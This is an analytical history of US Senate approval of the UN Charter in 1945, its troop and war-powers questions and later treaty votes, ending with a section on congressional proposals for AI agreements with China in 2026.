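Senators could approve the Charter without reservations partly because it left open the issue behind the most important reservation of 1919, the commitment of American troops. Under Article 43, members promised to make armed forces available to the Security Council, but only under later agreements on the troops' number, type, readiness and general location. Each country would ratify its agreement by its own "constitutional processes", a phrase both chambers had used in 1943. Senators could therefore vote for the Charter in July without approving the use of any troops.

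This delay allowed senators to vote for the same text with opposite expectations. Willis, who had tried to keep the country out of the war, voted for the Charter and said it was safe to support partly because Congress kept the power to decide how far American soldiers could be used abroad. Warren Austin also voted for it, but he argued that under the Charter a serious breach of the peace anywhere would count as an attack on the United States, and that the president could use whatever force was needed to enforce the law.

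Scott Lucas, an Illinois Democrat, agreed with Austin that the president could send troops to carry out a treaty, and said presidents had used force abroad without Congress more than a hundred times. But he admitted that for something on the Charter's scale "there are no precedents". *From Versailles to San Francisco* (Golove, 1999) explains that this was because earlier presidents had mostly sent small forces to protect Americans or police disorder in weak countries, with little danger of a wider war.

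The American veto did not settle this dispute, because the delegate would cast it on the president's instructions. Golove points out that the Charter moved power from Congress to the president rather than from Washington to the United Nations. The veto could satisfy senators who worried mainly about foreigners commanding American soldiers, but those who worried about the president's power had to wait for the agreements.

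Some supporters of the Charter saw the danger of leaving the agreements until later. Lucas warned colleagues not to vote for the Charter expecting to "draw the military teeth" from it when the agreements came before Congress. Walter George said Congress could not whittle down the obligation without repudiating the treaty. Their remarks suggest that some senators disagreed.

### Treaty, joint resolution or the president alone

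Senators argued more about who would approve the Article 43 agreements than about who would order the troops into action. There were three possibilities.

| Form | Approval needed | Positions in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | Dulles, Connally and Vandenberg expected this in July |
| Joint resolution | Ordinary majorities in both chambers | Lucas wanted this in July, and Connally came to favor it |
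| President alone | None from Congress | Taft thought it might be legally possible |

John Foster Dulles told the committee that he had "no doubt whatever" that the agreements would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and that the whole American delegation had thought so. Connally agreed. Vandenberg told the Senate on 24 July that no other reading had "remotely occurred" to him.

Lucas argued that the House should vote too, because the agreements concerned raising and governing armed forces, powers the Constitution gives to Congress as a whole. Golove finds that internationalists also had a tactical reason to include the House. They feared isolationists would make a second stand against the agreements, and did not want the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties to help them. Under that rule, a third of the Senate plus one could have blocked the agreements, leaving the Charter in force but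 without American troops.

Robert Taft doubted that a joint resolution would achieve much. He said that if the president could make such an agreement without a treaty, he could probably make it without asking Congress. Taft did not want the president to do that, but his remark gave other senators more reason to fear being bypassed.

Truman answered from Potsdam, where he was meeting Stalin and the British. His message, dated 27 July, reached the Senate on the day of the vote. He wrote that when the agreements were ready he would ask Congress for "appropriate legislation to approve them". Alben Barkley, the majority leader, told the Senate that Truman wanted to remove any suspicion that he would bypass Congress with an executive agreement. Lucas went further and told reporters that the message committed Truman to action by both chambers and strengthened the case that the agreements were not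 treaties.

Forrest Donnell, a Missouri Republican, found the message less clear. The word "legislation" suggested that Truman would go to both houses, but Donnell thought the message could also be read as leaving Truman free to choose the Senate alone, or as leaving the choice open. He said that his vote for the Charter did not mean he accepted any of these readings. Barkley did not press him to choose one. The press read the message much as Lucas did, and Papers Past's *Charter Ratified* reported that Truman would go to both houses.

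The House had its own reason to welcome the promise, since earlier in the year it had voted 288 to 88 for a constitutional amendment that would have ended the Senate's special role in treaties. Golove argues that senators gave way because of this vote, public anger at the Senate's record and the threat of submitting the Charter itself to both chambers. The threat was probably more effective than the amendment, which could not pass without two-thirds of the Senate. Truman submitted the Charter as a treaty, so the Senate kept its power over the Charter itself, but it lost much of its claim to the agreements that would supply the troops.

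Postponing the troop question made the vote more lopsided, but the Charter would probably have passed without it. Twenty-nine of the 89 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Congress took up the question four months later, and most of those supporters accepted an answer that gave the president considerable power.

### The United Nations Participation Act

The Participation Act was the main law implementing the Charter. It set out how the president would appoint American representatives to the United Nations and what he could do to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Senate passed it on 4 December 1945 by 65 to 7. Two weeks later the House debated it for two hours and passed it by 344 to 15, according to Turner. The presiding officers had signed the final bill, S. 1580, by 20 December, according to the Congressional Record (1945). Truman signed it that day.

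Section 6 settled how Congress would approve Article 43 agreements. The president could negotiate them, but they would take effect only if both chambers approved them by an act or joint resolution. Once Congress had approved an agreement, the president could supply the forces it listed whenever the Security Council called for them, without another vote in Congress. The law gave him no authority to supply more than the agreement allowed.

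Roosevelt and Dewey had both favored something close to this by the end of the 1944 campaign, after Joseph Ball's question about troops. Wheeler proposed an amendment that would have required Congress to decide every case, as Lodge's reservation had.

Connally replied that an invasion could be over before Congress had finished debating it. William Knowland, a California Republican, pointed out that the Senate had already spent about five days on the bill, about as long as Germany had taken to overrun the Netherlands. The Senate rejected Wheeler's amendment.

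In 1944 Vandenberg would not let an American representative commit the country to war without Congress. By 1945 he opposed even a firm requirement to keep Congress informed of discussions that might lead to the use of force, because the Security Council might need to keep its plans secret. He could fairly say that Congress would already have approved the size of the force, though this argument depended on there being an agreement.

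House members were somewhat uneasy about the distinction between policing and war. John Robsion, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether the country would be at war if the other side fought back. Pete Jarman, an Alabama Democrat, conceded that it would be if the fighting spread far enough, but said this would not be an aggressive war.

The opposition grew only from two senators to seven, even though the law settled the question the Charter had left open. But the vote is a rough guide to how the Senate would have voted in July on a Charter containing the same rule, because by December the United States was already a member, 24 senators did not vote, and the law needed only a simple majority. Some senators may have accepted section 6 because they thought the Charter already obliged them to.

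The administration kept legislators of both parties involved after the law passed. Connally and Vandenberg were delegates to the first General Assembly in January 1946, and Sol Bloom and Charles Eaton were alternates, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation to the General Assembly and Staff* (1946).

### No agreements, and then Korea

Congress never had to vote on an Article 43 agreement, because no country concluded one. The five permanent members of the Security Council could not agree on how large the forces should be or whether each power should contribute equally. According to Golove, the United States proposed 20 ground divisions, 3,800 aircraft and a large naval force including 90 submarines, far more than any of the others suggested. The talks failed as relations with the Soviet Union broke down. Congress had set a rule for approving Article 43 forces, but it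 was unclear what rule applied if a president wanted to fight in the United Nations' name without them.

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council and so could not veto its response. On 27 June the Council recommended that members help South Korea. Truman cited the Council as authority for sending American forces. American Foreign Relations' *The Constitution* points out, however, that he had committed air and naval units before the recommendation. He soon sent ground troops as well, and never asked Congress to authorize the war.

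Truman could probably have had a vote in Congress. When a clerk read his decision to intervene in Korea to the House, members cheered and then voted 315 to 4 to extend the draft, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *President Harry Truman's 1950 Decision to Intervene in Korea*. But Lucas, now the majority leader, advised Truman against seeking formal approval. Mary Dudziak, in *Forever War Chronicles* (2023), concludes that Truman bypassed Congress for political reasons and without much thought, and quotes a recollection that "nobody thought of it at that time".

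Taft protested on 28 June 1950 and later accused Truman of having "usurped power". Turner finds this inconsistent, because Taft had said during the Charter debate that he was willing to let the president carry out definite obligations. But Taft had meant obligations that the United States had defined in advance, and in 1950 no agreement defined the country's obligations.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the votes of 1945 gave Truman the authority he used:

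- Louis Fisher, in *The Korean War* (1995), argues that Truman acted unlawfully. As Turner summarizes the argument, the Constitution required Congress to approve the war in advance, and the Charter created no duty to fight without an Article 43 agreement.
- Turner replies that the United States accepted the basic duty when it ratified the Charter. James Tunnell, a Delaware Democrat, had asked in July 1945 what would happen if there was never any agreement. Lucas answered that the country would still be "legally and morally bound" to furnish forces.
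- Golove thinks the public and the Senate changed the understanding of the Constitution in 1945, so that a president may join limited United Nations operations without a vote, subject to Congress's power to stop him. He does not extend this to major wars.

Fisher makes the stronger argument about the law Congress passed. Section 6 waived a further vote only for forces that Congress had already approved, and Congress had approved none. Lucas's answer to Tunnell shows that he thought the country had an obligation, but not who in the government could decide to meet it. Turner shows that several leading senators believed the president could act alone. But Willis and others had voted for the Charter because they believed he could not, and the Senate never had to choose between the two views.

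The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Truman's Decision to Intervene in Korea* therefore goes too far in claiming that Congress approved both measures on an explicit agreement that it kept its war power. Senators broadly agreed that Congress would approve the Article 43 forces. Beyond that, their understandings differed, and nothing required them to put a common one in writing. Presidents benefited from the lack of a written agreement. Dudziak's *The Gloss of War* describes Korea as a principal precedent for later claims that a president can use force without Congress.

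### The Connally reservation

The Senate was more careful in 1946, when it considered the International Court of Justice. The United States had joined the court by ratifying the Charter, but members did not have to answer every case brought against them. Wayne Morse of Oregon proposed that the United States accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Other countries that had accepted it could then sue the United States over legal disputes without asking its consent each time.

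Morse's resolution already excluded matters within domestic jurisdiction, but the court itself would decide which matters those were. Connally objected to this and persuaded the Senate to add the words "as determined by the United States of America". The Senate approved the amended resolution on 2 August 1946 by 62 to 2.

The reservation let the American government block a case by declaring the subject domestic. It also weakened the government's position when it wanted to sue, because the country it sued could generally invoke the same reservation. In 1945 Connally had defended, without reservations, a Charter that left open who would decide what was domestic. A year later, when foreign judges might have had the final say, he wanted the American government to decide, and most of the senators who had voted for the Charter agreed with him.

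## Why the Charter passed, tested against later treaties

Writers on the Charter have explained its 89-to-2 majority in five main ways. Polls, senators' own statements and later treaties offer some means of checking each one:

- Roosevelt's administration involved legislators of both parties while the text could still change. If this decided the result, treaties prepared in the same way should do better than treaties that presidents present finished.
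- Pearl Harbor and the war changed public opinion. In that case, support should have risen before the consultations began, and popular treaties should usually pass.
- The veto made the text acceptable, since no other country could order Americans to fight. If terms matter most, treaties that ask little of the United States should pass easily.
- Democrats held both the presidency and the Senate in 1945, whereas Wilson faced a Republican Senate. If that was the reason, treaties should pass when one party holds both and fail when the parties divide them.
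- The Senate voted before the wartime alliance broke down. If timing was decisive, support should have been slipping by the summer of 1945, and later treaties should fail when relations sour before the vote.

### What the polls measured

Shortly before the San Francisco conference, the National Opinion Research Center, then at the University of Denver, published a report compiling the wartime polls on a world organization. *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities* (Elmendorf and Sun, 2015) includes two more polls from the summer of 1945.

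| Question | Pollster | Date | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you like to see the United States join the League of Nations?" | Gallup | October 1937 | 26% |
| Join a league of nations after the war? | Gallup | A May poll before the United States entered the war | 37% |
| Same question | Gallup | June 1942 | 60% |
| Same question | Office of Public Opinion Research | October 1943 | 62% |
| "Belong to some kind of world organization", or stay out? | National Opinion Research Center | September 1944 | 64% |
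| Same question | National Opinion Research Center | December 1944 | 62% |
| Join "a world organization with police power to maintain world peace"? | Gallup | Spring 1945 | 81% |
| Join the United Nations? | Office of Public Opinion Research | June 1945 | 85% |
| Should the Senate approve the Charter? | Gallup | July 1945 | 64% |

The Gallup figures that Turner cites exaggerate the shift in opinion because Gallup also changed its question. The 1937 question named the League, which had a poor reputation by then. The 1945 question mentioned world peace, and the National Opinion Research Center thought that phrase raised the number of yes answers. A few months earlier, 62 percent had said yes to the Center's own, more neutral question.

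But the rise from 37 to 60 percent was measured by a single question, asked before and after Pearl Harbor. Sixteen months later the figure had hardly moved. Most of the change had therefore happened before the first senators joined the State Department's planning in the early summer of 1942. This is the best evidence that the war, not the administration's method, created the public support.

*American Foreign Relations* also stresses the change in public attitudes, but claims that Roosevelt and Hull neither understood nor appreciated it. Some of their officials did notice it. According to Wertheim (2019), in *Instrumental Internationalism*, Sumner Welles told the State Department's planners in May 1942 that every poll showed the public willing to join an organization "with teeth". The planners didn't trust this mood to last.

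The support was broad but not very deep. In March 1945 the National Opinion Research Center asked what the American delegates should promise at San Francisco. Among the public, 50 percent wanted them to join an organization and promise American forces if needed, as did 73 percent of people who had been to college. In July, 64 percent wanted the Senate to approve the Charter, only 3 percent were opposed, and the other 33 percent had not heard of it or had no opinion. A senator who voted yes therefore took little risk with the voters.

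Public opinion had less effect when it threatened the Senate's own power. Gallup found that 54 percent in October 1943 and 60 percent in May 1944 favored approving treaties by simple majorities of both chambers. According to Time, only 19 percent wanted to keep the Senate's special role, but the Senate kept it.

### Whether the publicity campaign made the difference

Haynes and Ignatieff, in *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*, give most of the credit for the Charter's passage to the State Department's public campaign. Between October 1944 and June 1945 the department held 335 meetings with leaders of private organizations. It distributed more than two million publications, ran a weekly radio program and helped make a short film that went to over 16,000 theaters. Haynes and Ignatieff call the department's leadership and its partnerships with these organizations "the essential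 difference between success and failure".

The polls support a weaker claim. The campaign probably strengthened support among people who were likely to write to a senator, but it did not create the majority. Support for belonging to an organization was 64 percent in September 1944, just before the campaign began, and 62 percent in December, two months into it. Among people with a college background, support then rose from 84 to 91 percent by March 1945, but it stayed at about 52 percent among those who had not gone beyond grade school. This fits Haynes and Ignatieff's finding that the department sought out well-educated audiences.

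### Senators who had not made up their minds

Senators were more cautious than the public. On 18 March 1945 the newspaper PM published a confidential poll of 49 Democratic and 38 Republican senators. According to the results reprinted by the National Opinion Research Center, 49 of the 87 would vote to join the new organization, four probably would, none would vote against it, and 34 would not commit themselves. The 53 likely supporters were eleven short of the 64 needed if every senator was present.

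Many of the uncommitted senators said they needed more information. Some wanted to know how the organization would vote and what small countries could do in it. Public opinion had evidently made it hard to oppose the organization outright, but it had not yet persuaded two-thirds of the Senate to support a particular text. After the San Francisco conference, the Associated Press interviewed 75 senators and found 52 ready to approve the Charter and none opposed, according to Haynes and Ignatieff. The two polls covered different numbers of senators, so they cannot show how many changed their minds during the conference. They do suggest that reservations were a greater danger to the Charter than outright defeat.

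Republican participation probably helped the Charter pass. In a Fortune survey of January 1945, 77.1 percent of Roosevelt's voters were willing to take their chances on a peace planned by him and his cabinet, but only 24.4 percent of Dewey's voters were. Vandenberg and Dulles could recommend the Charter to people who would not accept it on the administration's recommendation alone.

### How historians divide the credit

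In *FDR and the Creation of the U.N.*, Hoopes and Brinkley (1997) blame the League's defeat mainly on Wilson's "absolute rigidity". They think nearly 80 percent of the Senate supported the basic idea of collective security in 1919. If so, method mattered a great deal, because a more flexible president might have won approval for the League without a second world war to change people's minds. But they also find that by 1945 most Americans regarded the rejection of the League as a serious mistake and no longer thought the oceans could protect them. Roosevelt therefore had a more receptive public than Wilson, as well as a better method.

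Robert Divine's *Second Chance* (1967) tells the story through private campaigners such as Hamilton Holt and Clark Eichelberger, who kept working for an international organization in the 1920s with little money or attention. But Divine did not think they had converted the whole country to their ideals. In a passage that Hoopes and Brinkley quote, he argues that the public's emphasis on security showed "the continuing strength of nationalism". Americans wanted to live in peace without constant involvement abroad. This helps explain why former isolationists could vote for the Charter without giving up much of what they believed.

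Wertheim looks for the explanation earlier, in the State Department's 1942 planning. Until then, many American planners had preferred to police the world with Britain alone. They turned to an organization open to every country largely because they feared the public would find an Anglo-American alliance imperialistic. At a meeting on 21 March 1942, Benjamin Cohen, one of Roosevelt's advisers, warned that the public might not support the program if they waited. Welles agreed, and the planners decided to set up the organization before the war ended.

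On this account, the planners chose the organization's form and timing with public opinion in mind, so three of the five explanations are hard to treat as separate causes. Wertheim also thinks the near-unanimous vote shows that the conferences of 1944 and 1945 mostly refined a plan already in place. His evidence on what the planners wanted is very good, but this claim goes too far for the Senate, where 34 senators were still uncommitted three years after that meeting.

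Stephen Schlesinger's *Act of Creation* (2003) concentrates on the San Francisco conference. *No Miracle in San Francisco*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, criticizes the book as mostly reliant on earlier books and short on analysis, and treats the status of the great powers as the conference's central issue. The conference settled the text the Senate voted on, but a history of the diplomacy cannot by itself explain why 89 senators accepted it.

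### What the veto did and did not change

Haynes and Ignatieff find no evidence that differences between the Covenant and the Charter explain why one failed and the other passed. They are right about the veto, at least. Hoopes and Brinkley point out that the United States could have blocked decisions of the League's Council too, since the Council could act only by unanimous vote, but Lodge's supporters still wanted their reservations.

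The more important difference was that the Charter contained nothing like Article X. Its planners had also dropped the League's automatic sanctions, and the Charter left the supply of troops to later agreements. These changes addressed the main complaint of 1919, so they very likely had some effect on the vote.

Senators wanted a veto for the United States, but they would not have accepted every version of it, and a disagreement over its scope briefly threatened the Charter. In early June 1945 the Soviet delegation insisted that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. According to Hoopes and Brinkley, Vandenberg warned Stettinius that Republicans might end their cooperation unless confidence in the conference was restored. Harry Hopkins, who was in Moscow for Truman, raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

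### How much time the Charter had left

Campbell argues that the public's loss of confidence in the Allies that winter revived isolationist feeling. He thinks that after Yalta the administration could no longer abandon the organization without admitting to the public that each great power was pursuing its own aims. Polls quoted by Hoopes and Brinkley show confidence still falling during the San Francisco conference. Trust in the Russians was 45 percent, ten points lower than after Yalta. The share of the public that expected the organization to keep the peace for a generation or longer fell from 49 percent when the conference opened to 32 percent by early June.

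Yet 85 percent still wanted to join, even as Americans were losing confidence in the Soviet Union and in the organization's chances. So the Senate would probably have voted much the same way in the autumn of 1945. A vote in 1947 is harder to judge, because by then senators would have been asked to give a veto to an open rival.

### Party control and the later record

Since 1946, presidents have pursued treaties under several combinations of consultation, party control and timing. The table lists the president's party first, then the Senate majority party.

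| Agreement | President and Senate | Senators' part before signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havana trade charter | Democratic, Democratic | Committee hearings on a draft in 1947 | Dropped in 1950 without a floor vote |
| INF treaty | Republican, Democratic | Observer group from 1985 | Approved 93–5, May 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Democratic, Republican | Observer group during the talks | Approved 74–26, April 1997 |
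| Kyoto Protocol | Democratic, Republican | Byrd–Hagel resolution, 95–0, July 1997 | Never submitted |
| Test Ban Treaty | Democratic, Republican | Little direct part in the talks | Rejected 48–51, October 1999 |
| New START | Democratic, Democratic | Briefings to a bipartisan working group | Approved 71–26, December 2010 |
| Disabilities convention | Democratic, Democratic | No observer group | Failed 61–38, December 2012 |

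Party control generally doesn't explain treaty votes well. The Senate approved the INF and chemical weapons treaties when the president's party was in the minority, and rejected the disabilities convention when the president's party held the majority. The proposal to join the World Court failed in 1935 even though Democrats, President Roosevelt's party, held 69 of the 96 seats.

The size of the majority still matters, because it determines how many votes a president needs from outside their party. In 1945 the Charter needed 8 votes from outside the Democratic Party and received 36. New START needed 7 Republican votes and received 13. The disabilities convention needed 13 and received 8.

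The Havana charter, which would have created an International Trade Organization alongside the United Nations, failed even though it did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In February 1947 Vandenberg and Eugene Millikin, the Colorado Republican who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, got Truman to promise that future trade agreements would include an escape clause for industries hurt by imports. Millikin's committee held hearings on a draft of the charter that spring. Fifty-three countries signed the finished text in March 1948, and in April 1949 Truman asked Congress to approve it by joint resolution.

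Democrats controlled both chambers by then, but the charter had few enthusiastic supporters. Protectionists thought it would lower tariffs too far, while business groups that wanted freer trade complained that it let other countries keep too many controls. Negotiators had accepted many of those controls to get so many countries to sign. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held hearings in 1950 but took no vote, and in December the administration announced that it would not resubmit the charter. Early hearings were not enough to get the charter approved, because its compromises had offended both sides at home.

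### Senators as observers

The closest later parallel to San Francisco is the Senate Arms Control Observer Group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation regards the group as partly a response to the Senate's failure to approve several nuclear agreements that presidents signed in the 1970s. On 3 January 1985 the Senate unanimously passed a resolution recommending the group. The next day the Republican leader, Bob Dole, and the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, named senators from both parties to join the official delegation at arms talks with the Soviet Union (U.S. Senate, *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets*, 1985). President Ronald Reagan endorsed the idea (Federation of American Scientists, *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*).

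These senators could watch the talks and question the negotiators, but unlike Connally and Vandenberg they did not negotiate. This partly answered George Hoar's old objection that senators should not judge a treaty they had helped to make.

The INF treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, was the group's first success. An account from the American negotiating side in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes efforts throughout the talks to keep a core group of senators informed. But by the same account, the process did not suit casual involvement, and interest in Congress grew mainly near the end. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. The House endorsed it the following April by 393 to 7, a vote that the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) called symbolic.

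The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 to 5 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*), after defeating a final series of amendments. It was the first nuclear agreement between the superpowers that the Senate had approved since 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan thanked Byrd and Dole for their leadership and invited both to the exchange of documents in Moscow.

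The treaty had advantages besides consultation. It was an election year, and according to The Foreign Service Journal, both parties wanted the treaty to succeed. Reagan had spent years warning against the Soviet Union, so few Republicans could accuse him of being soft on it. A Democratic president with the same observers might have won fewer votes.

### Bargaining after signature

The Chemical Weapons Convention had an even longer bipartisan history. The Reagan administration began it, George H. W. Bush's signed it and Bill Clinton's submitted it to the Senate (Clinton, 1997). The Observer Group had followed the talks. None of this guaranteed the votes. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, reminded colleagues in the Congressional Record that the White House had withdrawn the treaty in September 1996, on the day the Senate was due to vote.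 Dole, by then running against Clinton for president, had expressed doubts about it.

The administration then negotiated again, this time with senators. Talks between Clinton and Trent Lott, the Republican leader, and between Helms and the Democrat Joseph Biden produced 28 agreed conditions. Dole endorsed the treaty. On the morning of the vote, Clinton sent Lott a letter promising to withdraw from the treaty if it caused chemical weapons to spread, and The Independent reported that this won Lott over. According to the Acronym Institute, Lott still thought the country only "marginally better off" with the treaty, but he worried about the credibility of promises made by presidents of both parties.

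The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 to 26 (Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*). All 45 Democrats voted yes, as The Spokesman-Review reported, so 29 Republicans must have joined them. The ban was to take effect five days later with or without the United States, and American chemical companies would have faced trade sanctions if the Senate had refused. That deadline gave Majority Leader Trent Lott a reason to settle, one that senators did not have in 1945.

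New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, followed a similar course. The Obama administration briefed the National Security Working Group, the successor to the Observer Group, during the negotiations. After the signing, it promised more money to modernize nuclear weapons, which Jon Kyl of Arizona, a Republican co-chairman of the working group, had demanded. Kyl still voted no, but thirteen other Republicans voted yes, including Richard Lugar of Indiana, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. The consultations and the money may have helped win them, but Kyl's vote shows that accepting concessions does not commit a senator to voting yes.

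### Popular treaties that failed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the hardest case for the view that public opinion decides whether a treaty passes. In 1999 polls, about four in five Americans favored it. In 1992, before the treaty talks began, Congress had passed a law halting American nuclear tests. Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and submitted it to the Senate a year later, but Helms refused to hold hearings. Democrats demanded a vote in the summer of 1999, and Lott suddenly offered one, with less than two weeks to prepare.

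By then Republican opponents had been working quietly against the treaty for months, and the administration had no Republican senator who could do what Vandenberg had done. Sixty-two senators asked Lott to put off the vote, but a few Republicans would not agree. On 13 October the treaty failed to get even a simple majority, winning only four of the 22 Republican votes it needed.

Many opponents also doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests or catch other countries that cheated. Consultation might have eased some of these doubts, but it could not have removed the ban on testing, which was the treaty's purpose. The defeat shows that public support alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that better preparation would have changed the result.

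The disabilities convention required much less of the country. Its supporters said that American law already met its standards, and the resolution before the Senate stated that the treaty would require no new legislation. Disability organizations, veterans' groups and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce campaigned for it. Dole, who was 89 and disabled by a war wound, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair.

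Opponents, led by a home-schooling organization, argued that a United Nations committee might interfere with parents' decisions about their children. Supporters answered that the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2012, 36 Republican senators signed a letter opposing any treaty vote in the session after the November election. That was enough senators to defeat a treaty, as the signers of Lodge's round robin had been in 1919. On 4 December, the convention fell five votes short. Like the Charter, it had a modest text and the support of a broad coalition of private groups, but these were not enough against a smaller group that cared intensely and that many Republicans listened to.

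### A resolution that worked against a treaty

Byrd and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, used a resolution of principle in 1997 to narrow what a president could accept. Governments were preparing to meet at Kyoto in December to set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The Byrd–Hagel resolution stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries also accepted commitments in the same period. The Senate passed it on 25 July by 95 to 0.

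Senators who wanted a climate treaty, including John Kerry of Massachusetts, voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution along with senators who wanted none. The Connally resolution drew a similar coalition in 1943, but it asked for an organization and left the terms open, whereas Byrd-Hagel set a condition that anyone could check against the finished treaty.

Hagel and several other senators went to Kyoto as observers. The protocol set no limits for developing countries, so it failed the Senate's test. Clinton's administration signed it in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. Early advice helps a treaty only if the president can get it into the text. The senators had spoken early enough to influence the negotiators, but the negotiators accepted terms that other governments wanted and the Senate had already refused.

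### When events overtake a treaty

Timing decided the fate of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter had not been certain of 67 votes even before the invasion, and afterwards he had no chance of getting them. On 3 January 1980 he asked Byrd, then the majority leader, to halt the debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*. Both countries observed its limits until it expired in 1985.

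The Senate still accepted new commitments after the wartime alliance broke down. In 1948 Vandenberg and the State Department wrote a resolution encouraging regional defense under the Charter, and the Senate passed it by a large majority. In July 1949 the Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty by 82 to 13. The same hostility that made a treaty with the Soviet Union harder to pass helped this one, because it was directed against the Soviets. Timing therefore affects which commitments the Senate will accept more than how many.

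### Where the evidence cannot decide

Consultation with both parties fits the outcomes of these cases better than party control or public support alone. The INF treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START all had such consultation, and all passed. But presidents may consult more when they already expect to win, which makes the comparison less convincing. All three were also arms treaties on which experienced Republicans had worked for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention still needed new concessions after signature, so consultation during the talks cannot have been enough by itself.

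The war explains the general willingness to join an organization in 1945 better than anything the administration did. Public support rose first in the polls, and it rose most around Pearl Harbor. Public opinion explains less about why senators accepted the Charter's terms. In March 1945, 34 senators were still waiting to see what kind of organization it would be, although most of the public was already in favor. The text and the consultations could both have won them over, but we can't tell how much each contributed because senators had helped shape the text. For example, the great-power veto reassured the eight senators Hull consulted in 1944, but Hull had also shown them the draft in private and asked what they thought.

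The later treaties also cannot show whether the Charter would have passed without Republican delegates. Its margin was so wide that the administration might still have won if it had handled Congress less carefully. But it might then have had to accept reservations and take them back to the other governments. The clearest benefit of the bipartisan method in 1945 may therefore have been a resolution of ratification without reservations.

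## Congress and international AI agreements up to December 2026

No president has submitted a treaty on AI to the Senate, so the best evidence of what members of Congress would accept comes from the letters, bills and resolutions they have backed. In September 2026 a group of Democratic senators asked for a formal agreement with China, and no Republican joined them. Republicans and Democrats have worked together more on domestic AI safety rules and on keeping American technology from China.

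### A letter from seventeen Democrats

On 23 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and sixteen other senators wrote to President Donald Trump seeking a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Trump was due to begin talks with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington the next day. All seventeen senators were Democrats, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

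In the letter, quoted at length in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the senators said the talks should cover standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify that both sides were keeping the agreement. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. As a precedent, they cited the nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, in which two hostile governments agreed on ways to check each other's compliance. They did not want domestic safeguards to wait for a deal.

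The letter was much more specific than the Connally resolution of 1943, but it had far less support. Only a little more than a third of the 47 senators who sat with the Democrats signed it. Senators who did not sign were not necessarily opposed, since some may have disliked only the pause and nobody had to vote on the letter.

House Democrats made similar requests. On 14 September, Gold (2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*) reported that Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was collecting support for a letter urging Trump to lead an international effort on a global AI framework. On 18 September, according to IANS, another group that included Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera of California called for sustained talks with China about AI safety. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

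Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went furthest. On the day of Van Hollen's letter, they unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would work with the State Department to pursue international agreements on a ban. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says the bill would also use export controls and coordination with allies, and that people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

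Some in the technology industry objected that the United States should not pause without an international agreement, but Casar did not think the country should wait for one. His bill would begin the American pause before the diplomacy, whereas Van Hollen's group had asked Trump to consider a pause that both countries would observe.

Others had raised the idea of a treaty before these Democrats did. In June 2025, Beall told a House hearing that "we may need a treaty" to keep competition with China from ending in mutual destruction (Beall 2025). He combined this with a promise to out-compete China commercially and militarily, and he wanted the talks to be narrow and to depend on verification. In September 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi in the conservative Washington Examiner, but he did not endorse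 the Sanders–Casar ban.

### A Republican test for talks with China

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana gave the clearest Republican position in a May 2026 letter to five senior officials, in which he warned about AI and argued against a broad agreement. *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) prints the letter in full. Banks wrote it after the AI company Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defense. He thought it was unclear whether people could keep the most powerful systems under control, but he also wanted the United States to be the first to build AI that can improve AI research better than humans can.

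Banks rejected what he called arms control-style agreements with China. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had a long history of breaking its international commitments and that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He accepted talks on a narrower range of issues, limited to policies that the United States should adopt for its own security even knowing that China might cheat. He thought it was worth asking China to adopt those policies too.

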